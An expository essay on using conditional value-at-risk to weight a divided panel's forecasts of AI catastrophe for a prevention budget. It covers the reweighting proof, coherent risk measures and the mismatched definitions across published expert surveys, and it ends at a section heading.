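# Conditional value-at-risk as a way to weight disputed forecasts of AI catastrophe

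## The decision problem and the basic terms

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is a risk measure from finance. It is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. CVaR is also provably equal to the largest expected loss that can result from shifting probability towards the bad cases, as long as no probability grows by more than a fixed factor. This makes it a candidate for problems in which the probabilities are disputed. Governments face such a problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe while experts disagree about how likely one is.

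### One budget, two forecasts

Suppose an official must set a yearly budget for preventing an AI catastrophe. The money could pay for safety research or inspections of AI developers. It could otherwise go to hospitals, so the official wants the budget to rise and fall with the danger.

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculated how the best prevention budget changes with the probability of extinction. In the baseline case of Jones's model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of gross domestic product in each of the ten years. If the starting risk is 0.5 per cent, the best budget falls to 8.3 per cent, so an official who halves the estimated probability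 should roughly halve the budget too. Both figures depend on guesses about how well prevention works, and the best budget in the model can be zero where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Experts differ by far more than a factor of two. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic answered 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that this is a 250-fold gap.

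The official cannot easily dismiss either side. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and all the concerned participants were specialists in the field. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and each could summarise the other's case well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The institute had picked people because they disagreed, so the pair of figures shows how far apart informed people can be but gives little evidence of how common such gaps are. Still, a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in the same year also found a very wide spread, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI still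 vary widely, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Probability, loss and expected loss

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an event is; 0.25 is the same as 25 per cent. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The expected loss is the sum of the losses in all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A house worth 200,000 pounds with a 1 per cent chance of burning down has an expected loss of 2,000 pounds, although the owner will lose either the full 200,000 pounds or nothing.

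For AI, the event needs a definition before anyone can attach a probability to it. The survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that wording will serve here. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat catastrophe as one event with one size of loss, and set that loss to 1. If catastrophe does not happen, the loss is 0. With *p* for the probability of catastrophe, the expected loss is

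*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Expected loss then equals the probability of catastrophe, so a forecast of 25 per cent gives an expected loss of 0.25. An official who prefers to count in lives or money can multiply the final result by the number of lives or amount of money that a catastrophe would destroy.

This simplification leaves out disasters that fall short of the definition, however terrible, and disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be. It also makes the experts' disagreement look simpler than it is. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study were much closer together when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader range of severe harms, so part of the gap between them depends on the particular event and date in the question. If the members of a panel answered slightly different questions, their forecasts would differ partly for that reason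 and partly because they really disagreed, and no weighting rule could separate the two afterwards.

### A panel of ten experts

Two camps are too few to show how the rules for combining forecasts behave. Take instead an invented panel of ten experts, all of them credible in the official's eyes, who give these probabilities of catastrophe:

0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent.

To combine the forecasts, the official gives each expert a base weight, which is the expert's share of influence before any pessimistic adjustment. The weights add up to 1. The official has no reason to favour any expert, so each gets 0.1. The average forecast, which statisticians call the linear pool, is the sum of the forecasts after each is multiplied by its weight. Here it is 9.87 per cent.

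The panel's median is only 3.5 per cent, and seven of the ten experts gave forecasts below the average. The average is higher than the median because of the two highest forecasts, which together make up about three quarters of it. Without the expert at 50 per cent, the average would be 5.4 per cent. An official who uses the average therefore already gives the pessimists a lot of influence. Averaging weights the experts equally, but a forecast of 50 per cent can raise the result much more than a forecast of 0.1 per cent can lower it.

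### Known chances and ambiguity

An average forecast of 9.87 per cent is a different kind of number from the chance of drawing a marked card from a pack, and decision theorists use a standard example to explain why. Daniel Ellsberg proposed it in 1961, and Van Oosten and Wang (2025) use a version of it in *Aggregate then evaluate*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, so the chance of drawing red is one third and the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of blue can justify both choices, because the first implies that blue has a chance below one third and the second implies a chance above it.

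This second kind of uncertainty, about which probabilities are right, is called ambiguity. The people in Ellsberg's example are avoiding it, and whether that is sensible or inconsistent has long been disputed.

The official with ten forecasts is in much the same position as someone betting on blue. Each forecast is like one possible filling of the urn. But one of the urn's 61 possible fillings must be correct, whereas all ten experts could be wrong. Several experts may also have taken their figure from the same argument, in which case their forecasts are not independent.

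Lohn goes further and doubts that experts should be asked for a single probability. For example, an observer might see only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But any of the three unseen sides might have a star, so the actual chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn argues that in AI risk, this kind of ignorance far outweighs ordinary randomness.

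Lohn therefore divides an expert's opinion into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A forecast of 25 per cent fits shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 just as well as shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert with no doubts about the evidence and an expert with almost no evidence can thus report the same figure, and any rule that uses only the reported figures will treat them alike. This is a fair objection to everything that follows. An official can partly address it by asking each expert how strong the evidence is on either side, as Lohn recommends, but someone must still turn the answers into a budget.

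### Three rules for a divided panel

The simplest course is to average the experts' forecasts and plan as though the probability of catastrophe were 9.87 per cent. The ordinary rules of probability require this if the official believes that each expert has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The same result follows from Jones's model, in which expected welfare falls in direct proportion to the starting risk. Other things equal, the best budget is therefore the same for a panel that averages 9.87 per cent as for ten experts who all say 9.87 per cent. Anyone who wants a more cautious rule because the experts disagree has to explain why the official should not rely on the equal weights.

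Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, argue that averaging expert estimates may lead to poor decisions when the question is unprecedented or very complex and the estimates lie extremely far apart. They imagine one expert who says a container of water is freezing and another who says it is boiling. If one of them must be right, any weighting close to equal describes tepid water, which both experts rule out. The example applies only partly to AI, because a catastrophe either happens or does not, and it is coherent to act on an intermediate probability. But it does show that the average can represent a view that nobody on the panel holds.

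At the other extreme, the official can adopt the worst credible forecast, here 50 per cent, and ignore the rest. This approach follows the maxmin rule, which Van Oosten and Wang trace to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Under this rule, the official judges each action by its worst expected result over a set of probabilities, then chooses the action whose worst result is best. If prevention cuts the risk by the same proportion whichever expert is right, the worst expected result always comes from the highest forecast. The rule has the advantage of needing no weights, but the result depends on who counts as credible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, as Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. If the official admits an eleventh expert with that forecast, the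 worst credible forecast rises from 50 to 99 per cent, while the average rises only to about 18 per cent.

The official can take a middle course by giving the experts with the highest forecasts more than their base weight, up to a fixed multiple of it called the cap factor, *k*. The extra weight comes from the experts with the lowest forecasts. If *k* is 2, no expert can hold more than 20 per cent of the total weight, so the most pessimistic permitted weighting gives 20 per cent to each of the five experts with the highest forecasts. The result is the average of those five forecasts, 19 per cent. If *k* is 1, no weight can shift, and the result is again the average forecast. If *k* is 10, the expert with the highest forecast can take all the weight, and the result is 50 per cent.

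CVaR across the experts is this capped rule. It limits how much one alarming forecast can influence the budget, and it lets the official choose how cautious to be by setting *k*, a choice that no fact about AI can settle. One drawback is that the official reaches the figure of 19 per cent by giving no weight to the five most optimistic experts, which is not obvious from the figure alone.

### Published parts and a new assembly

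All the parts of this procedure are already in the literature. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) present CVaR as a worst case over a set of probability distributions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) covers machine-learning prediction when the right distribution is uncertain, and describes how to choose the decision with the lowest CVaR over a set of candidate distributions. Jones shows how to convert a probability into a budget.

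For human experts, the nearest precedent is Athanassoglou and Bosetti's study of how much the European Union should invest in solar energy research when experts disagree about its effect on costs. They started from equal weights, as the official does, and then examined the best and worst results over all weightings within a certain distance of equal. On their data, doubling the investment was likely to pay off even after they allowed for the disagreement.

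Athanassoglou and Bosetti limit the total distance the weights can move, rather than capping each expert's weight. They measure distance by squaring each expert's change in weight, adding the squares and taking the square root, so one expert can gain a lot if the others change little. On the ten-expert panel, doubling the weights of the top five experts and removing the other five amounts to a distance of about 0.32 and gives a forecast of 19 per cent. The worst weighting within that distance gives the expert at 50 per cent about 36 per cent of the weight, which raises the forecast to 25 per cent. For an official whose main worry is the influence of a single outlier, the cap is the stricter safeguard in this case.

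No published work appears to apply CVaR to a panel of forecasts of AI catastrophe. The procedure combines existing parts and has no record of use by which to judge it.

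## How conditional value-at-risk becomes a worst-case reweighting

The average of the worst losses equals the average loss under the worst capped reweighting, and proving this takes little more than arithmetic.

### The average of the worst cases

CVaR builds on an older measure called value-at-risk. The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest amount that the loss has at least probability α of not exceeding. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common choices of α.

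Suppose a city has a 60 per cent chance of no storm damage next year, a 25 per cent chance of 10 million pounds of damage, a 10 per cent chance of 50 million and a 5 per cent chance of 100 million. The value-at-risk at level 0.75 is 10 million pounds, because damage has an 85 per cent chance of staying within that amount and only a 60 per cent chance of staying within any smaller amount. The value-at-risk would still be 10 million if the worst storm did 100 billion pounds of damage instead of 100 million. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, warn that value-at-risk can miss considerable risks beyond the threshold in this way.

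CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases, so it does respond to the size of the largest losses. Guan, Jiao and Wang (2022), in *A reverse ES (CVaR) optimization formula*, note that it is now the standard risk measure in the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital. For the city at α = 0.75, the worst share is a quarter of the total probability. The two most damaging storms supply 0.05 and 0.10 of it. The remaining 0.10 has to come from the 10-million storm, which has a probability of 0.25, so only part of that case counts. In millions of pounds, the average is

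(0.05 × 100 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.10 × 10) ÷ 0.25 = 44.

The expected damage over all cases is only 12.5 million.

In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided splitting cases by assuming that no single amount of loss had a positive probability. They dropped that assumption in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), which extended CVaR to losses that take separate values. A catastrophe that either happens or does not is a loss of that kind, and careless definitions of CVaR give badly wrong answers for it. Suppose its probability is 1 per cent, its loss is 1, and α is 0.95. The worst 5 per cent of cases then consists of 1 per cent catastrophe and 4 per cent no catastrophe, so CVaR is 0.2. The value-at-risk is 0. Averaging all losses at or above the value-at-risk would include every case and give 0.01, the ordinary expected loss, while averaging only the losses strictly above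 it would give 1. *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Shida and Ito, 2025) uses these two averages as lower and upper bounds on CVaR, which here differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result in 1999 was a way to compute CVaR without first finding the worst cases. With *L* for the loss and *k* = 1/(1 − α) for the cap factor, the formula is

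CVaR = min over *t* of { *t* + *k* × E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] }.

Here E is the expected value under the original probabilities, and max(*L* − *t*, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds *t*, or zero if it does not.

The formula can be read as the expected total cost to a city that puts *t* million pounds into a reserve before the storm season. If the damage exceeds the reserve, the city must raise the rest in an emergency, and each pound raised costs *k* pounds, where *k* is 4 at α = 0.75. With no reserve, the expected total cost is 4 × 12.5 = 50 million. With a reserve of 10 million, it is 10 + 4 × (0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 90) = 44 million. Reserves of 50 million and 100 million bring it to 60 million and 100 million. The lowest of these totals, 44 million, is the CVaR.

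Each extra pound in the reserve costs £1 and saves £*k* if the damage exceeds the reserve, so it is worth adding as long as the probability of that is above 1/*k*, or 1 − α. Below 10 million, that probability is 0.40, so an extra pound saves £1.60 on average. Above 10 million, the probability drops to 0.15 and the average saving to £0.60. The best *t* is therefore 10 million, which is the value-at-risk.

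Sometimes several values of *t* do equally well. At α = 0.85, for instance, the city could choose any reserve between 10 and 50 million, because the probability that the loss exceeds the reserve is exactly 0.15 throughout that range. Guan and colleagues state that, in general, the best values of *t* run from the lowest to the highest α-quantile, where an α-quantile is a loss level below which a share α of the probability lies. Value-at-risk is the lowest of these values.

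The formula is most useful when the decision-maker can change the losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that one can search for the best decision and the best *t* together. A city choosing the height of a flood wall therefore does not have to work out the worst quarter of cases separately for each height. If the list of scenarios is finite and the losses depend linearly on the decision, the search becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

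### The dual representation and its proof

The reweighting version starts from a reference distribution *P*, which is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker began with. For the city, *P* is 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent. Let *Q* be any other assignment of probabilities to the same cases, adding up to 1, in which no case has more than *k* times its probability under *P*. The dual representation is the theorem that

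CVaR = max over all permitted *Q* of E_*Q*[*L*],

where E_*Q*[*L*] is the expected loss when *Q* replaces *P*.

The worst permitted *Q* assigns the largest loss its maximum allowed probability, then does the same for the next largest, and so on until the total reaches 1. The last case to receive any probability gets the remainder, which may be less than its cap, and all milder cases get zero. With *k* = 4, the city's figures are as follows.

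| Damage (millions of pounds) | Probability under *P* | Cap (4 × *P*) | Probability under the worst *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 (no real limit) | 0 |

The expected damage under this *Q* is 0.20 × 100 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.40 × 10 = 44 million pounds, the same as the average of the worst quarter.

The proof for any finite number of cases has two steps. The first shows that no permitted *Q* has a higher expected loss than the one built by filling. Any other permitted *Q* leaves some case below its cap while a milder case still has some probability. Suppose we move probability from the mildest case that still has some to the worst case below its cap, stopping when the mild case is empty or the bad case reaches its cap. The expected loss cannot fall, because the probability has moved to a loss at least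 as large. Each move empties one case or fills another, so finitely many moves produce the filled *Q*, whose expected loss is therefore the maximum.

The second step is to show that this maximum equals the tail average. Dividing every probability in the filled *Q* by *k* returns the cases at their caps to their original probabilities, leaves the last case with part of its original probability, and makes the total 1/*k* = 1 − α. These cases and parts of cases make up the worst 1 − α share. The average loss over that share is the sum of the losses multiplied by these reduced probabilities, divided by 1 − α. Dividing by 1 − α is the same as multiplying by *k*, which restores the probabilities in *Q*.

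The minimisation formula follows almost at once. Whatever number *t* is, the loss is never more than *t* + max(*L* − *t*, 0). For every permitted *Q*, then,

E_*Q*[*L*] ≤ *t* + E_*Q*[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] ≤ *t* + *k* × E_*P*[max(*L* − *t*, 0)],

where the second inequality holds because *Q* never gives a case more than *k* times its probability under *P*. So no value of *t* can bring the formula below the worst permitted expected loss. Now set *t* to the loss in the last case that received any probability, 10 million for the city, and let *Q* be the filled distribution. The first inequality becomes an equality, because *Q* gives nothing to losses below *t*. So does the second, because every case with a loss above *t* is at its cap. The minimum over *t* and the maximum over *Q* therefore meet at the same number.

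Shida and Ito state the theorem with 1 + *d* in place of *k*. They let each probability grow by a factor of at most 1 + *d* and show that the action with the lowest worst-case cost is also the one with the lowest CVaR at level *d*/(1 + *d*). If there are *m* equally likely cases and *m*/*k* is a whole number, CVaR depends only on the worst *m*/*k* cases. For ten equally weighted experts and *k* = 2, those are the five highest forecasts, which averaged 19 per cent on the panel.

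The cap is 1/(1 − α) because the tail here has size 1 − α. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) defines the tail the same way but prints the cap as 1/α, which would be right if α were the size of the tail. At α = 0.95, the correct cap lets a probability grow twentyfold, whereas 1/α would let it grow by about 5 per cent.

The theorem limits how high each probability can go but lets it fall to zero. In the city's worst case, the outcome of no damage, originally the most likely of the four, has zero probability, just as the five most optimistic experts on the panel lost all their weight. A decision-maker who finds that too harsh can take a weighted average of the expected loss and the CVaR. With equal weights, every case keeps at least half of its original probability, and the panel's figure falls from 19 to about 14.4 per cent.

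### From the expected loss to the worst possible loss

At α = 0 the cap factor is 1, so no probability can rise, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, none can fall either. The only permitted *Q* is *P* itself, and CVaR is the ordinary expected loss. The minimisation formula also works here, but *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (Ghossoub, Hall and Saunders, 2020) points out that there may be no best *t*, only a value that the formula approaches as *t* goes towards minus infinity. If the loss has a lowest possible value, such as the city's zero, setting *t* to that value gives the minimum.

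As α approaches 1, the cap factor grows without limit and CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. If there are finitely many cases, CVaR reaches that loss before α reaches 1. The city's worst storm has a probability of 5 per cent, so at α = 0.95 the cap factor of 20 is just enough to raise that probability to 1. CVaR is then 100 million pounds, and a higher α cannot raise it.

Between these limits, CVaR changes continuously as α changes, whereas value-at-risk can jump. For the city, value-at-risk is 10 million pounds at α = 0.85 and 50 million at any level slightly above. Rockafellar counts continuity among the advantages of CVaR. It matters to a decision-maker who has no firm reason to choose 0.85 over 0.86, because that choice could multiply value-at-risk by five.

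### A single catastrophe

For an AI catastrophe with probability *p* and loss 1, there are only two cases to fill. The catastrophe comes first, and its probability rises from *p* to *kp*. If *kp* is less than 1, the rest of the probability goes to the case without a catastrophe, where the loss is 0, and the expected loss is *kp*. If *kp* is 1 or more, the catastrophe takes all the probability and the expected loss is 1. Therefore

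CVaR = min(*kp*, 1).

The minimisation formula gives the same answer. For *t* between 0 and 1, its value is *t* + *kp*(1 − *t*), a straight line in *t*, so the minimum is at one end. The value is *kp* at *t* = 0 and 1 at *t* = 1, so the minimum is the smaller of *kp* and 1.

The table shows CVaR in per cent for several probabilities and cap factors.

| Probability *p* | *k* = 1 (α = 0) | *k* = 2 (α = 0.5) | *k* = 5 (α = 0.8) | *k* = 10 (α = 0.9) | *k* = 20 (α = 0.95) | *k* = 100 (α = 0.99) |
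|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An entry of 100 means that the worst permitted reweighting already makes catastrophe certain, so a higher *p* or *k* cannot change the result. This saturation begins when *p* reaches 1/*k*, which is a low probability at the levels commonly used in finance. At α = 0.95 the rule gives the same result for a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe as for a 50 per cent risk, and at α = 0.99 the same is true of 1 per cent and 50 per cent. A bank has thousands of possible losses of different sizes, so the worst 5 per cent of its cases still contains a range of outcomes to average, whereas the worst 5 per cent may consist entirely of catastrophe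 when that is the only loss considered.

Below saturation, the rule multiplies every probability by the same number, *k*. With *k* = 20, an official who starts from 0.1 per cent ends at 2 per cent, and another who starts from 1 per cent ends at 20 per cent, so they are still a factor of ten apart. Each result is the probability of catastrophe under the most pessimistic *Q* that the cap permits, not a forecast.

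Value-at-risk would be much less useful here. It is 0 when *p* is at most 1 − α and 1 when *p* is higher. At α = 0.95, an increase in *p* from 5 to 5.1 per cent would take the official from ignoring the catastrophe to treating it as certain.

### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a larger family that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, defined by four properties. In the version for losses that Ghossoub and colleagues use, a risk measure *R* turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies these axioms:

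- Monotonicity: if the loss *X* is never larger than the loss *Y*, then *R*(*X*) ≤ *R*(*Y*).
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying a loss by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies its risk by λ, so *R*(λ*X*) = λ*R*(*X*).
- Cash invariance: adding a certain loss *c* adds *c* to the risk, so *R*(*X* + *c*) = *R*(*X*) + *c*.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so *R*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *R*(*X*) + *R*(*Y*).

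Two popular measures violate these mild-sounding conditions. Value-at-risk is not subadditive, as Föllmer and Weber show with a pair of rare events. Suppose each of two accidents has a 4 per cent chance of happening, costs 100 and rules out the other. At α = 0.95, the value-at-risk of each accident is 0. The chance that one of them happens is 8 per cent, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100, which is more than the sum of 0. The CVaR of each accident is 80 and that of the pair is 100, which is less than the sum of 160.

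The other measure is the expected loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the loss varies. This measure can break monotonicity. If a coin toss decides whether the loss is 0 or 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the mean plus two standard deviations is 1.5. A certain loss of 1 scores only 1, even though it is never better than the coin toss and is worse half the time.

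A theorem connects the axioms with disputed probabilities. It states that a risk measure *R* is coherent if and only if it is the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions on the cases. Rockafellar credits Artzner and colleagues with a version for finitely many cases, and his own more general version adds a technical condition about limits.

The first direction is easy to check. An expected loss under one fixed distribution satisfies all four axioms, and taking the maximum over many distributions preserves them. For subadditivity, the expected loss under the distribution that is worst for *X* + *Y* is the sum of the expected losses for *X* and *Y* under that distribution, and each of these is at most the maximum for that loss alone. The converse relies on a duality principle from convex analysis, the study of bowl-shaped functions and sets without dents.

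Choosing a coherent risk measure therefore means choosing a set of distributions to worry about. If the set contains only *P*, the measure is the expected loss. If it contains every distribution over the cases with positive probability under *P*, the measure is the worst possible loss. Rockafellar also describes a measure whose set contains every distribution that keeps the total probability of each group of cases fixed, while the probabilities within a group vary freely. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that gives no case more than *k* times its probability under *P*. The same factor applies to every case, however likely or severe.

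Other limits on the set produce other measures. Shida and Ito also examine a limit on the squared changes in the probabilities, which for equally weighted experts is the distance that Athanassoglou and Bosetti used for solar research. As long as the limit is not too loose, the worst expected loss is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the ten-expert panel, at the distance considered earlier, the multiple is 1, so the worst expected loss is the mean of 9.87 per cent plus the standard deviation of 15.19, or about 25 per cent, which matches the result from reweighting. If the limit is too loose, the formula fails because it would require negative probabilities for the mildest cases, as in the coin toss with two standard deviations.

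Föllmer and Weber question one of the four axioms, positive homogeneity, in finance because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much an investor scales it up. They prefer convex risk measures, a wider family that does not require this axiom. These measures still take the worst case over distributions, but first subtract a penalty from the expected loss under each one, with larger penalties for less plausible distributions. A hard cap has no graded penalty, so with *k* = 2 it fully includes a distribution that exactly doubles the probability of catastrophe but excludes one that multiplies it by 2.01. Artzner and colleagues devised their axioms for financial risks, which leaves open whether the axioms justify a rule for disputed beliefs.

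### The reference distribution

Föllmer and Weber stress that the general theory of risk measures needs no probability distribution at the outset. CVaR does need one, because its cap of *k* times the original probability is undefined without that probability. Rockafellar allows that *P* may be "just a way to begin" and suggests that a decision-maker might consider alternatives to test the dangers of trusting it too much. But the cap limits every alternative that CVaR permits, so if *P* gives an outcome a probability of zero, every permitted *Q* does too, whatever *k* is.

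Capping the ratio also permits a smaller absolute increase when *P* is low. With *k* = 2, an official whose *P* puts catastrophe at 25 per cent must consider 50 per cent, while one who starts from 0.1 per cent need only consider 0.2 per cent. That offers little protection if the low figure is badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic put catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. An official who took *P* from the sceptic would need *k* = 250 for the worst permitted *Q* to reach the concerned participant's figure. But with *k* that large, any official whose *P* put catastrophe at 0.4 per cent or more would have to treat it as certain. Raising *k* is therefore a poor way to correct a badly chosen *P*, and when experts disagree, the choice of *P* is in dispute.

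## Collecting the forecasts and setting the base weights

To replace the invented panel with real experts, the official needs forecasts that answer the same question and a base weight for each forecaster. Surveys of AI risk contain many forecasts, but these seldom answer the same question.

### One event, one deadline, one policy and a recent date

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three researchers' public estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of these figures would mean very little, because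 Irving's could cover centuries and Williams might give a much lower one if he assumed regulation. To be usable together, forecasts must share the same event, deadline and policy assumption, and be recent enough to reflect the current state of AI.

Definitions of AI catastrophe vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold when it surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive, roughly 800 million, within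 five years. Damage of 100 billion dollars or 50 deaths counts only as a major harm event. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave a major harm event a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and an AI catastrophe a 2 per cent chance.

Definitions that sound alike can also differ. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the institute's 2023 study of sceptical and concerned participants. It defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI systems hold all the power but people live comfortably would not qualify, though it might well count as "severe disempowerment" in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. When the participants instead forecast the chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within five years, the median was 1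 per cent among sceptics and 32 per cent among concerned participants. The gap was 32-fold, compared with 250-fold for existential catastrophe at the start of the study.

The deadline matters because some experts disagree mainly about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, so a deadline of 2100 falls between them. The question in the survey of AI researchers has no deadline, and an official who borrows it should add one that fits the decision. Jones's budget model, for instance, needs the risk over ten years. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, so the official would have to estimate a ten-year figure from the first two.

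If experts expect governments to respond well, their forecasts already include some of the prevention that the official has yet to pay for. The official should therefore ask how likely catastrophe is if nobody adds to current efforts. Saeri and colleagues came close to this with a business-as-usual scenario, in which the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In a second scenario, with practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. The institute instead varied the speed of AI progress, and LEAP's median expert put catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10 per cent if it is rapid.

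Older forecasts rest on an outdated picture of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest among 169 superforecasters and subject experts that ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The survey of AI researchers and the study of sceptical and concerned participants date from 2023. Even recent forecasters have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. About a year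 later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Anyone who gave a low risk in 2022 because powerful AI seemed distant no longer has that reason, though they may have others. The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of how experts disagree than of the current probability.

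| Forecasters | Date | Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), about 3% (experts) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: 22 participants | April–May 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Final medians 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
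| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, 100 billion dollars or comparable harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, under business as usual |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2%, 5% |

The forecasts in the table each cover a different event, so an official cannot simply pool them. The best available option is to ask a new panel one new question and check its answers against the published figures.

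### What the published figures leave out

Expert-level CVaR, the capped rule that shifts weight between experts, depends on the highest forecasts in the panel, which cannot be worked out from a median. LEAP's median of 2 per cent by 2050 would be the same whether the most pessimistic tenth of the panel had answered 5 per cent or 50. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, as Kauk reports, and the high answers pulled the mean to more than three times the median. The official therefore needs every individual answer. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, and Rosenberg and colleagues list each participant's forecast in an appendix.

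A confidence interval around the mean does not show how far apart the experts were. Saeri and colleagues give an interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but that shows only how precisely they measured the mean. Their 24 figures also cannot be added up to give a total risk, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under weapons or under dangerous capabilities. The experts gave substantial probability to both catastrophic and more moderate outcomes, which suggests that many were unsure how large the harm would be. An official who asks only about catastrophe would miss this uncertainty.

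More discussion is unlikely to remove the need for weights. Forecasts in the 2023 study hardly converged, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Sceptics started from the precedent that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the precedent that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

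### Whether there are two camps

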